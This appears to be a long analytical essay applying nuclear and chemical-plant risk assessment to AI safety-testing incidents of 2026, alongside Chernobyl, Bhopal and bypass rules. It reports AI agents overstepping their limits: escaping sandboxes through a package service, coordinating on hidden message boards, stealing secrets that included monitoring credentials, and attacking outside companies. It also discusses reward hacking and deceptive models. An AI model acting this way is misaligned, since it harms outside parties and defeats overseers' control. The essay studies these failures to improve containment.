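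Joint failures at nuclear plants are becoming too rare for analysts to study. Ma and colleagues report that US plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events that completely disabled a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues think the field may need a new estimation method. AI testing has a much weaker basis for estimates, with a handful of known incidents and few counts of the runs that went well.

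### Shared uncertainty

The product rule can underestimate the probability of a joint failure even when the barriers are physically independent. This happens when the analyst is unsure of each barrier's failure probability and the same uncertainty applies to all of them.

Suppose that each of the three barriers fails with probability 0.001 against a weak model and 0.1 against a strong one. The testers have not measured this model yet and consider both equally likely. For any one barrier, the average failure probability is (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505. Cubing the average gives 0.000129, or about 1 in 7,800. But the three barriers face the same model, so either all of them have the low figure or all have the high one. The correct calculation cubes first and averages afterwards:

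(0.001³ + 0.1³) / 2 ≈ 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, about four times the cube of the average. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case where the model is strong and every barrier is weaker than the testers hoped. Averaging first gives this case too little weight because it also counts combinations of a low figure for one barrier and a high figure for another, which cannot occur here.

With the same numbers, the testers should give the second barrier about a 5% chance of failing before anything goes wrong. Once the first barrier has failed, the model is almost certainly the strong one, so they should raise that estimate to about 9.9%. The estimate rises because the first failure is evidence about the model that both barriers are meant to stop, not because it damaged the second barrier.

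Practitioners call this effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It also arises when one expert supplies all the estimates and is too optimistic about each one. Capability evaluations are unusually prone to it because they test models of unknown strength.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped to make software barriers independent by having different people write them. In this approach, called *N-version programming*, several teams would program the same task separately, and the computer would run every version and follow the majority. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption that separately written versions fail independently and published the result in 1986.

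Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

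Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong answer on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on roughly 125 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

They found no sign that the students had copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several programmers had made mistakes with the same awkward geometry, such as points that lie almost in a straight line. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published the mathematics of this in 1985, and the same mathematics applies to shared uncertainty. If some inputs are difficult for everyone, programs that fail independently on each input will still fail together more often than the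 product of their average failure rates would suggest.

Algirdas Avižienis and others at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed N-version programming, objected that the experiment did not follow their design rules, that students working alone did not represent professional teams well, and that more testing before the trial would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption, independence, and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. In their data, three programs voting together usually did better than one, though by much less than independence would predict.

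The critics had a point about realism, since 200 acceptance tests are few for software that might launch a missile. But although better testing would make failures rarer, the remaining failures might still not be independent, because the faults that survive may well be the ones that everybody finds hard. A larger experiment organised with NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, though Knight was one of its many authors, so it was not an entirely separate check. The result has held up as a warning against assuming independence, but it can't be used to set a beta factor for other software, because the amount of overlap depends on the task and the programmers.

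In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added a more hopeful result. If two teams use deliberately different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and their programs could then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Making sure that the programs fail on different inputs is therefore more important than separating the teams.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

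*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to the training meant to make AI models safe. It first calculates that ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, and nine of them add nothing. Even modest dependence makes joint failure much more likely than it would be under independence. With a beta factor of 0.1, the ten techniques fail together about 1 time in 100.

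The paper then compares seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. These include a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude with one another, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as they are to produce. Another is emergent misalignment, in which further training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.

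Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies now train models: human feedback, AI feedback, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these share almost all of their failure modes. Collusion is not a risk with human feedback, because people give the ratings, but the other failure conditions still apply. All three techniques depend on a person or an AI judging the model's output correctly, and on the model applying what it has learned to new situations.

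Other techniques share fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model, but the systems could also collude. Representation engineering adjusts the model's internal activity directly, so it does not depend on judging outputs or on systems not colluding, though it might fail on a model that became deceptive early in training. Using both would cover almost every condition on the list, much as Littlewood and Miller's result would suggest. But both could fail if the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

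Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their verdicts should be treated with caution because they rest on argument and reading, not on measured failures. The text names deception and collusion as possible weaknesses of iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. The table also lists the failure conditions that techniques share without showing how strongly their failures are correlated. Two techniques may share a condition that almost never occurs, or one that defeats each of them only occasionally and on different occasions. Calculating a joint probability from the table would require estimates of how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it holds.

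To keep the analysis focused, Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, although they consider these promising additional layers because they differ so much from the seven techniques. This is an important gap for the 2026 tests, because most of the barriers were outside the model. The paper is relevant to the model's own training, the one barrier that remained when testers removed the classifiers. If Dung and Mai are right about the cheap training techniques, a risk analyst should treat them as close to a single barrier, even though a company may have used several.

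### Accidents that are missing from the tree

The calculations so far assume that somebody has drawn the right tree. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems nobody can. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It is *tightly coupled* if one event follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built.

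Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new interactions. OpenAI's package service is a good recent example. It meant that agents didn't need a direct internet connection, but they used it as a message board and a way out of containment.

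Perrow's theory is hard to test, because after any accident one can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this criticism and doubted that the theory fitted even Three Mile Island. A similar event at another plant in 1977 had given a warning that the industry failed to pass on, which would make the accident foreseeable. One could similarly argue that the signs OpenAI's staff saw before July were a warning.

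Leveson, whose experiment with Knight had undermined one use of the product rule, later objected to the whole approach. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can happen when no component has failed. A favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The legs probably sent a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software took for contact with the ground, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. A fault tree of component failures would not have included this sequence of events, so it could not have been used to calculate its probability.

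Leveson proposes that engineers treat safety as a problem of control, asking which actions would be unsafe in which circumstances and whether the system as a whole prevents them. This approach describes AISI's tests better than a list of failed parts would. The internet connection worked as AISI intended and the classifiers were off on purpose, but no rule governed what the agents could do to strangers online.

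Practitioners of PRA accept part of this criticism. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served as an NRC commissioner, conceded in a 2004 article that the method dealt poorly with software, organisational culture and some human errors. He argued that nobody should base a decision on the number alone. A good analysis examines thousands of combinations of failures, shows engineers from different disciplines how their systems affect each other, and gives outside reviewers something specific to challenge. Defenders also point to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both a small leak and human error.

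NASA's history supports the defence. According to its handbook, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime it relied on qualitative methods, mainly one that examines the effects of each component's failure in turn. This method is poorly suited to finding accidents that require several failures. The fault tree lists those combinations of failures as its cut sets, so it would be worth drawing even if nobody trusted the probabilities.

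This reply is convincing for nuclear plants, which have stable designs and decades of records, but less so for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that classical PRA requires analysts to identify most failure modes in advance. Language models work in open-ended environments, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and their errors can be hard to see in the output, so the report describes the classical method as a poor fit without significant changes. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent also looks for a way through. If it finds one barrier closed, it may spend the next ten hours on another, and the chance that a given barrier fails then depends on what the agent has already tried.

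*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes such changes. Assessors start with what the system can do, knows and has access to, rather than a list of familiar dangers, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. The framework is meant to cover unprecedented abilities, which records of past failures cannot. The workshop report calls it robust and defensible. Its weakness is that many inputs have to be expert judgements, and the same few experts may err in the same direction on several barriers.

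Tests can already supply a few of the inputs. AISI's agents exceeded their remit in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. An analyst could use that rate for the first branch of an event tree covering those models on that kind of task. The later branches need conditional probabilities, such as the chance that monitoring misses an agent that has already exceeded its remit and found a way online. Analysts have little data on these beyond the incidents themselves.

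## Why the three conditions tend to arrive together

Testers choose whether to reduce safeguards and provide powerful tools, so these two of the three conditions behind the 2026 incidents are easier to assign a probability than most branches of an event tree. People who call the combination unlikely are usually treating all three conditions as chance events. Suppose a company switches off production safeguards in 2% of its runs, provides powerful tools in 10%, and leaves an unnoticed path out of the sandbox in 1%. If these were independent, all three would occur together in 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00002 of its runs, or 1 in 50,000.

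### What a cyber test requires

Runs without safeguards are not a random sample of a company's work. Many of them are capability evaluations, and a test of hacking ability needs powerful tools for the same reason that it needs the classifiers off. OpenAI tests internal and released models alike in this way. For such a test, the probability of the conjunction is

P(all three | cyber test) = P(reduced safeguards | cyber test) × P(powerful tools | cyber test, reduced safeguards) × P(weak containment | cyber test, reduced safeguards, powerful tools)

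The first two factors are close to 1, so the product is roughly equal to the third. At the imaginary company's rate of 1%, all three conditions hold in 1 in 100 cyber tests. If its runs without safeguards are all cyber tests, that is 1 in 5,000 of all its runs. This is ten times the first estimate, although none of the three separate rates has changed.

The chance of weak containment need not stay at 1%. Testers who know that the first two conditions are certain could seal these tests more tightly than any others, and the three conditions would then coincide less often than the calculation suggests. There are signs that the opposite happened. Anthropic concedes that a practice network full of fictional companies may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Someone who thinks a sandbox is meant to protect its contents has little reason to put much effort into sealing this one, even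 though the danger comes from the agent.

The tools can also weaken the containment directly. An agent that has to install software needs some route to the packages, and the package service OpenAI provided for this became the agents' main way out. OpenAI describes its network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. AISI's decision to allow internet access similarly gave agents a more powerful tool while weakening containment. Weak containment was the only one of the three conditions left to chance, and the demands of the test made it more likely.

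### One contractor and one package service

Suppose that three companies each build their own test environment, and each environment has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed internet connection. The chance that all three companies are exposed to the internet is one in a million. If they rent a single environment with the same 1% risk instead, that chance rises to 1%. The average number of exposed companies is 0.03 either way, but sharing lowers the chance that at least one is exposed from about 3% to 1%. Because sharing makes failures happen together, the number of companies affected is a poor guide to how often environments fail.

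The incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and reportedly Meta had at Irregular all come from one contractor's setup, so they are not three independent findings about test environments. The early version of Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's internal research model worked on different exercises months apart, but Anthropic found that they got out by the same route. If someone had recognised the January break-in when it happened, the route might have been closed before the later tests.

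At OpenAI, the package service connected cyber tests with work unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May needed files it could not reach for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get online through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note asking others to upload it. Agents learned from these ordinary tasks how to communicate through the service, weeks before agents in a cyber test used it to attack anyone. The shared credential gave many workloads the same access, so a beta factor near 1 would be more realistic than 0.1 for that part of the containment.

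The package service also affected how the models behaved. The agents that set up a message board in July ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and a route to the internet existed. In one of the training runs behind that model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made it more obvious to the agents that they could use the package service as a message board.

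If that is right, weak containment during training made the model more likely to exploit weak containment during a test. An event tree that gives "the agent strays" and "the sandbox leaks" independent probabilities would leave this out, because the same leak contributed to both.

Detection also shared components with containment. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included the package service's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The theft did not prevent the tool's alert, which had come more than two hours earlier. But one store held keys to both a barrier and the tool that was supposed to report its failure. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment, which eliminates this particular dependence.

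### Agents search for weaknesses

When two components of a power plant fail at random, neither failure makes the other easier to find, but an agent that wants to get out of a sandbox can try one weak point after another. Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible weak points, each independently open 1% of the time. An agent that tries one at random gets out 1% of the time. An agent with time to try them all gets out whenever at least one is open, which is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39% of the time.

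If an escape requires two flaws, an agent can also find them at different times, keeping what it learns about the first while it looks for the second. In July, agents shared discoveries through the message board, and some discoveries outlasted the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key, and code for using it, that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service's storage. The new agents used the key and code to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

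OpenAI's data give a good indication of why so many agents started searching. The 198 unsolved tasks were only 22% of ExploitGym's 898, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To work out how much likelier an unsolved task was to come up, one has to assume that the 93% counts distinct tasks and not messages. If agents discussed D tasks in all, 0.93D came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D from the other 700. The ratio of the two rates is

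(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) ≈ 47

The unknown D cancels out, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Because 93% is rounded, the ratio could be from about 44 to 51. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

If the 93% counts messages instead, then 47 is the ratio of average messages per task between the two groups. Either way, the ratio does not isolate the effect of a task being impossible, because the unsolved tasks probably also received more working time. An agent can finish an easy task and stop, but it may use its whole budget on a very hard one.

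METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the specified flaw. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 22%, since an impossible task should never be solved. Models may have obtained some of the correct answers by another route, which OpenAI apparently did not check. Or the creators' estimate may be too high.

The subject of the tasks also led agents to the package service. METR explains that agents asked to exploit a flaw in existing software often seek to download another version of it or look online for instructions. Without internet access, the package service was the obvious place to try. Agents found traces of other agents there, and after that the search no longer depended on what one agent could discover.

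More time made all this more likely. OpenAI found that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. The test's purpose required these large budgets, which also gave the agents more time to search.

The incidents at Irregular were similar, though the agents did not cooperate with each other. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the hidden text, and then found the real company. The internal research model lost its target because the exercise shut the target machine down after 24 hours, which matters only if an agent is allowed to work that long. The early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's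 harness blocked the command, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Mythos 5 is a partial exception. It reached the internet within about 30 actions, using credentials it found in the exercise, and may have been following a solution the exercise's designers intended. An incident of this kind can therefore happen even when the task is possible.

Anthropic later simulated capture-the-flag tasks that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated auditor running the simulations was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are too high for ordinary broken tasks. But they show that models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same situation.

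A long search also gives a model many opportunities to stop. The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 300 actions about 82% of the time. If it kept relying on the same justification for continuing, its decisions would be strongly correlated and it might go on indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. The Mythos 5 incident is some evidence for correlation, since the model decided early on that it was in a simulation and never seriously revisited that conclusion.

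### The effect of many runs

An incident that is very unlikely in one run can be likely over a whole testing programme. If each run has the same probability p of an incident and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one incident in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that no run has an incident. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. Multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions as if they were independent gave a low figure for p, 1 in 50,000. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one incident across the reviewed runs would be about 94%.

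| Probability per run | Expected incidents in 141,006 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 13% |

The chance of at least one incident over this many runs stays below 5% only if the probability per run is below about 1 in 2.7 million. Irregular's statement that it had fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations is therefore much less reassuring, because at that upper limit a programme the size of Anthropic's would average about 14 incidents.

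Any estimate of p from Anthropic's results depends on whether we count runs or incidents. Anthropic first reported six affected runs in 141,006, or 1 in 23,501. But four of the six were the Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model attacked the same company for much the same reason, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting those four as one incident gives three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 1 in 47,002, which is half the first rate.

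All the affected runs also took place in one contractor's environment. We can learn little from runs in a properly sealed environment about how often agents misbehave when they can get out, but including them lowers the average rate. If 5,000 of the 141,006 runs had used the faulty environment, the six affected runs would be 1 in 833 of them. Anthropic's two accounts do not give the actual number of runs in that environment.

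Anthropic also missed the January incident in its first search. Adding it makes seven affected runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 would not correct the estimate, because the missed transcripts seem to have been outside the original total and their number is not public. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would be worse. It gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first estimate, mainly because that search included a great deal of material unrelated to hacking.

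The same dependence weakens the 94% figure, which assumes that runs fail independently. Suppose that an environment has a 1% chance of an open connection and that, if it is open, 1 run in 500 leads to an incident. The average is still 1 incident in 50,000 runs. But if all 141,006 runs use this one environment, the chance of any incident is only about 1%, because the connection is probably closed. If it is open, the company should expect about 282 incidents. Spreading the runs evenly over 100 separately built environments would raise the chance of at least one incident to about 61%.

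A large number of runs makes a breakout nearly certain only if the environment already has a hole and each agent has some small chance of finding and using it. Whether any environment has a hole depends more on how many separate environments there are and how well people check them than on the number of runs. For a company with one main environment, checking the connection before the first run is worth far more than a low incident rate in earlier runs.

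### Was the confluence rare?

OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but none of those events was rare in this evaluation. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages since May.

The combination recurred quickly, which is the strongest evidence that it is not rare. OpenAI's rebuild of the package service had wiped the old messages, yet agents set up a new board the day after the tests resumed. METR found that the agent that started the main message board did not know that others had been using a different one for about five hours. Most of the agents ran on the same model with the same training, so these were hardly independent inventions. But they suggest that a similar test would probably have produced a message board again.

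About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board, or roughly 1% to 6% if the total was between 20,000 and 90,000. With this many agents, even rare behaviour can be almost certain to appear, and here a few agents were enough to start something that others could join.

OpenAI is right that this particular chain of events was rare, and nobody could reasonably have predicted it. It required a previously unknown flaw in the package service, exposed credentials, weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers, and the agents' apparently mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them. If any one of these had been missing, the agents might have attacked another target or made no progress.

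Some evidence also suggests that the behaviour was unusual among models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of the production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in task scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. These results support a narrower version of OpenAI's claim, that the incident depended on a model having a particular kind of training. They don't make the incident a coincidence, because OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to its own model.

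The broader class of event, in which an agent under test acts against real people or systems outside the test, was not rare in 2026. It happened in environments run by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. We can't calculate a rate from these three failures because nobody knows how many comparable environments exist. But if each environment had only a 1% chance of failing during the year, it would take about 300 of them to produce three expected failures, and probably far fewer organisations run such tests on the strongest models.

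"Unexpected" fairly describes what OpenAI's incident managers knew, but it reflects their preparation more than the odds. OpenAI's responders had seen warning signs in June. The company's new security design is less optimistic than its description of the incident, since it assumes that any individual workload, service or machine may be compromised, including through an undiscovered flaw.

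## Switching safeguards off on purpose: Chernobyl, Bhopal and the rules for bypasses

Nuclear and chemical plants also sometimes have to deliberately switch off a safeguard for a limited time and purpose, such as repairing a pump or testing how a reactor would cope with a power cut. Engineers call this a *bypass*. The best-known accident during a bypass destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Soviet scientists first explained the accident as an improbable combination of mistakes, much as OpenAI later explained its own incident. The official explanation of Chernobyl did not change until 1992.

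### The test at Chernobyl

A reactor needs electric pumps to supply cooling water even after it shuts down. If the plant loses outside power, the pumps stop until diesel generators can take over. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor, a type called the RBMK, planned to cover this gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off and can generate electricity as it slows. A test on Unit 3 in 1982 showed that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough. Unit 4 nevertheless went into operation in December 1983 without its own test under these conditions. Engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

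The 1986 test was planned for just before Unit 4 shut down for maintenance. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operators were to first reduce the reactor's power and isolate the emergency cooling system, which injects water if a pipe breaks. The 1984 and 1985 plans had included the same bypass.

The operators isolated the emergency cooling at 14:00 on 25 April. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours with the emergency cooling still off. Soon after midnight the power suddenly fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that are still unclear. At low power a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. To compensate, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They got the power back up to only 200 megawatts but went ahead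 with the test, although the procedure called for 700.

At 01:23:04 the Chernobyl operators cut off the steam to the turbine, and four of the eight main pumps began to slow down. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within three seconds the instruments registered a runaway rise in power, and six seconds after that a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

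Two features of the RBMK made this possible. First, its cooling water absorbs some neutrons, so when the water turns to steam the reaction can speed up and boil more water. Second, most of the control rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, pressing the shutdown button could therefore speed up the reaction, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

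### How the explanation changed

The Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented the first account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna in August 1986. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he maintained that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have caused it. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, based its report INSAG-1 on this account. Western writers also adopted it. *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*, for example, describes "an almost incredible series of errors".

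INSAG revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, and gave more weight to the reactor's design. The group admitted that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop any other. The Soviet presentation had not mentioned the flaw in the control rods. Two reports by Soviet commissions, published as annexes to INSAG-7, showed that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule.

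| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated the emergency cooling for over 11 hours | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it | None |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor | Probably none |
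| Left the water-level protection at its lower setting | They had disabled it | It still worked at that setting | None |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Against the rules | No rule forbade it, though one should have; it departed from the test procedure | Helped make the reactor unstable |
| Ran all eight main pumps | Unsatisfactory | No document forbade it, but some flow rates were too high | Probably helped make the reactor unstable |
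| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised | Made the reactor unstable and the emergency shutdown dangerous |

The bypasses that looked most damning in 1986 made little or no difference. The emergency cooling system would not have stopped a power surge that took a few seconds. If the operators had left the automatic shutdown connected, it would have inserted the withdrawn rods into the same unstable core about half a minute earlier. An investigator therefore can't assume that a safeguard mattered just because it was off.

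The shortage of rods did matter, but the operators probably didn't know how large it was. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated the figure, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. Analysts later put the figure at the equivalent of 8 rods just before the accident, when the minimum was 15. The operators understood the minimum as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that going below it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

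INSAG criticized the operators most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, instead of stopping to have someone evaluate the change. It also saw the long isolation of the emergency cooling as a sign that the plant took its safety systems lightly, even though the isolation did no harm. One of the Soviet commissions was more sympathetic to the operators. It pointed out that within six weeks of the accident the authorities had announced extra neutron absorbers for every RBMK and doubled the minimum number of rods, which would have made little sense if disobedience alone had caused the accident.

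Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought INSAG-7 still got some of the physics wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International, he denied that the high flow from the pumps had brought the water close to boiling as it entered the core. He had an interest in clearing the operators, just as the reactor's designers had an interest in blaming them. But INSAG also says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A disturbance in the pumps or a burst fuel channel might have set it off instead, and INSAG asks whether it matters which weakness came first when any of them could have been enough. It matters little to a risk analyst, because the probability of an accident depends on all the events that could have triggered one with the reactor in that state, and can be much higher than the probability of the sequence that occurred.

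Earlier incidents had revealed the design flaws. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 indicated that a local surge could damage an RBMK, and Chernobyl's Unit 1 had a fuel failure in 1982. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could increase the reaction. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised design changes, but never made them. He and his colleagues also planned to limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but the matter was apparently forgotten. According to INSAG, many people believed that the conditions in which the flaw would matter could never arise, but they arose "in almost every detail" during the 1986 test.

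### Bhopal

Chernobyl's operators switched off safeguards for a test, but at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, several safeguards were out of service at once during ordinary operation. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The resulting reaction heated the liquid until it escaped as gas, which killed thousands of people in the city.

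The plant's owner, an Indian subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide, had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the liquid cold. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby. Workers had disconnected the flare tower, which would have burned the gas, because part of its pipe needed replacing. The water sprays worked but did not reach high enough.

People still dispute how the water got in: Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while many others blame the washing of nearby pipes. The plant was in the same state that night either way. The scrubber and the flare probably could not have coped with so much gas, even in working order. Refrigeration would probably have helped more, by slowing the reaction and giving the staff time to respond. Each outage may have seemed tolerable to whoever approved it, especially as the plant had stopped making the chemical some weeks earlier.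 But the tank was still full, and someone needed to ask what protection remained with all these systems out of service together.

### How industry manages a bypass

US nuclear regulation requires plant operators to ask that question. In 1999 the NRC added paragraph (a)(4) to its Maintenance Rule. That paragraph requires operators to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before starting maintenance, including tests and inspections (NRC, *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*). The NRC added it because operators had not always done this voluntarily. NRC staff reported that inspectors had found many cases in which plants took equipment out of service without assessing the effect on safety, including some that increased the risk significantly (NRC, 1997).

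The assessment has to cover the whole plant. When the NRC proposed the change in *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998), it wanted operators to consider the cumulative effect of everything out of service, both before the work and during it. Many plants use a *risk monitor*, a program that holds the plant's fault trees and recalculates the risk whenever somebody marks a component as unavailable. Someone who wants to take a pump out of service can then see if another team has already shut down the generator that backs it up.

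Risk also depends on how long a safeguard is off, so the NRC (2024) measures a temporary increase in risk by its *incremental core damage probability*, the extra accident rate multiplied by how long it lasts. In its guidance, the NRC expects operators to use their assessments to identify the risky jobs and keep them short. Operators can also compensate for a missing safeguard, for instance by assigning someone to do the disabled system's job by hand. Some combinations of outages are not allowed. If both of two duplicate emergency systems are out of service, a US plant usually has only hours to restore one or begin shutting down.

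IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in chemical and similar plants, takes much the same approach. A company may keep operating with a safety function bypassed only if it has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough, and it must set a maximum duration for the bypass.

When the work is finished, someone has to restore the safeguard and check that it works. At Three Mile Island in 1979, two valves that should have let emergency water through were closed when the accident started, probably because staff had left them shut after a test two days earlier. An operator found and opened them after eight minutes. Nobody had intended the plant to run without that water supply, though the delay probably made little difference to the outcome.

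Chernobyl's operators could bypass some protective systems by connecting wires to accessible terminals. According to INSAG-7, the Soviet authorities responded to the accident by prohibiting bypasses of the emergency protection while an RBMK reactor was at power and by requiring two keys for a bypass.

### Calculating the risk of a bypass

Suppose that a plant has one initiating event every ten years and three independent barriers, which fail 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 of the time. The normal accident rate is

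0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or 1 accident in 100,000 years

If the operators switch off the first two barriers, each of them fails with probability 1, and the rate becomes

0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or 1 accident in 1,000 years

This is 100 times the normal rate, so three days in this state carry as much risk as 300 normal days. The increase would be easy to miss because the chance of an accident during those three days is still only about 1 in 120,000.

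| State of the plant for three days | Accident rate | Equivalent days of normal risk |
|---|---|---|
| All barriers on | 1 in 100,000 years | 3 |
| First barrier off | 1 in 10,000 years | 30 |
| First two barriers off | 1 in 1,000 years | 300 |
| First two off, with a temporary substitute that fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 years | 30 |

Repairing the two barriers one after the other would take six days and carry as much risk as 60 normal days. Repairing both at once would take three days and carry as much risk as 300 normal days. If two supervisors each approved one of the simultaneous repairs, each would expect 30 normal days' worth of risk, and they would miss the combined risk unless someone assessed the repairs together.

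### Why cyber tests break the method

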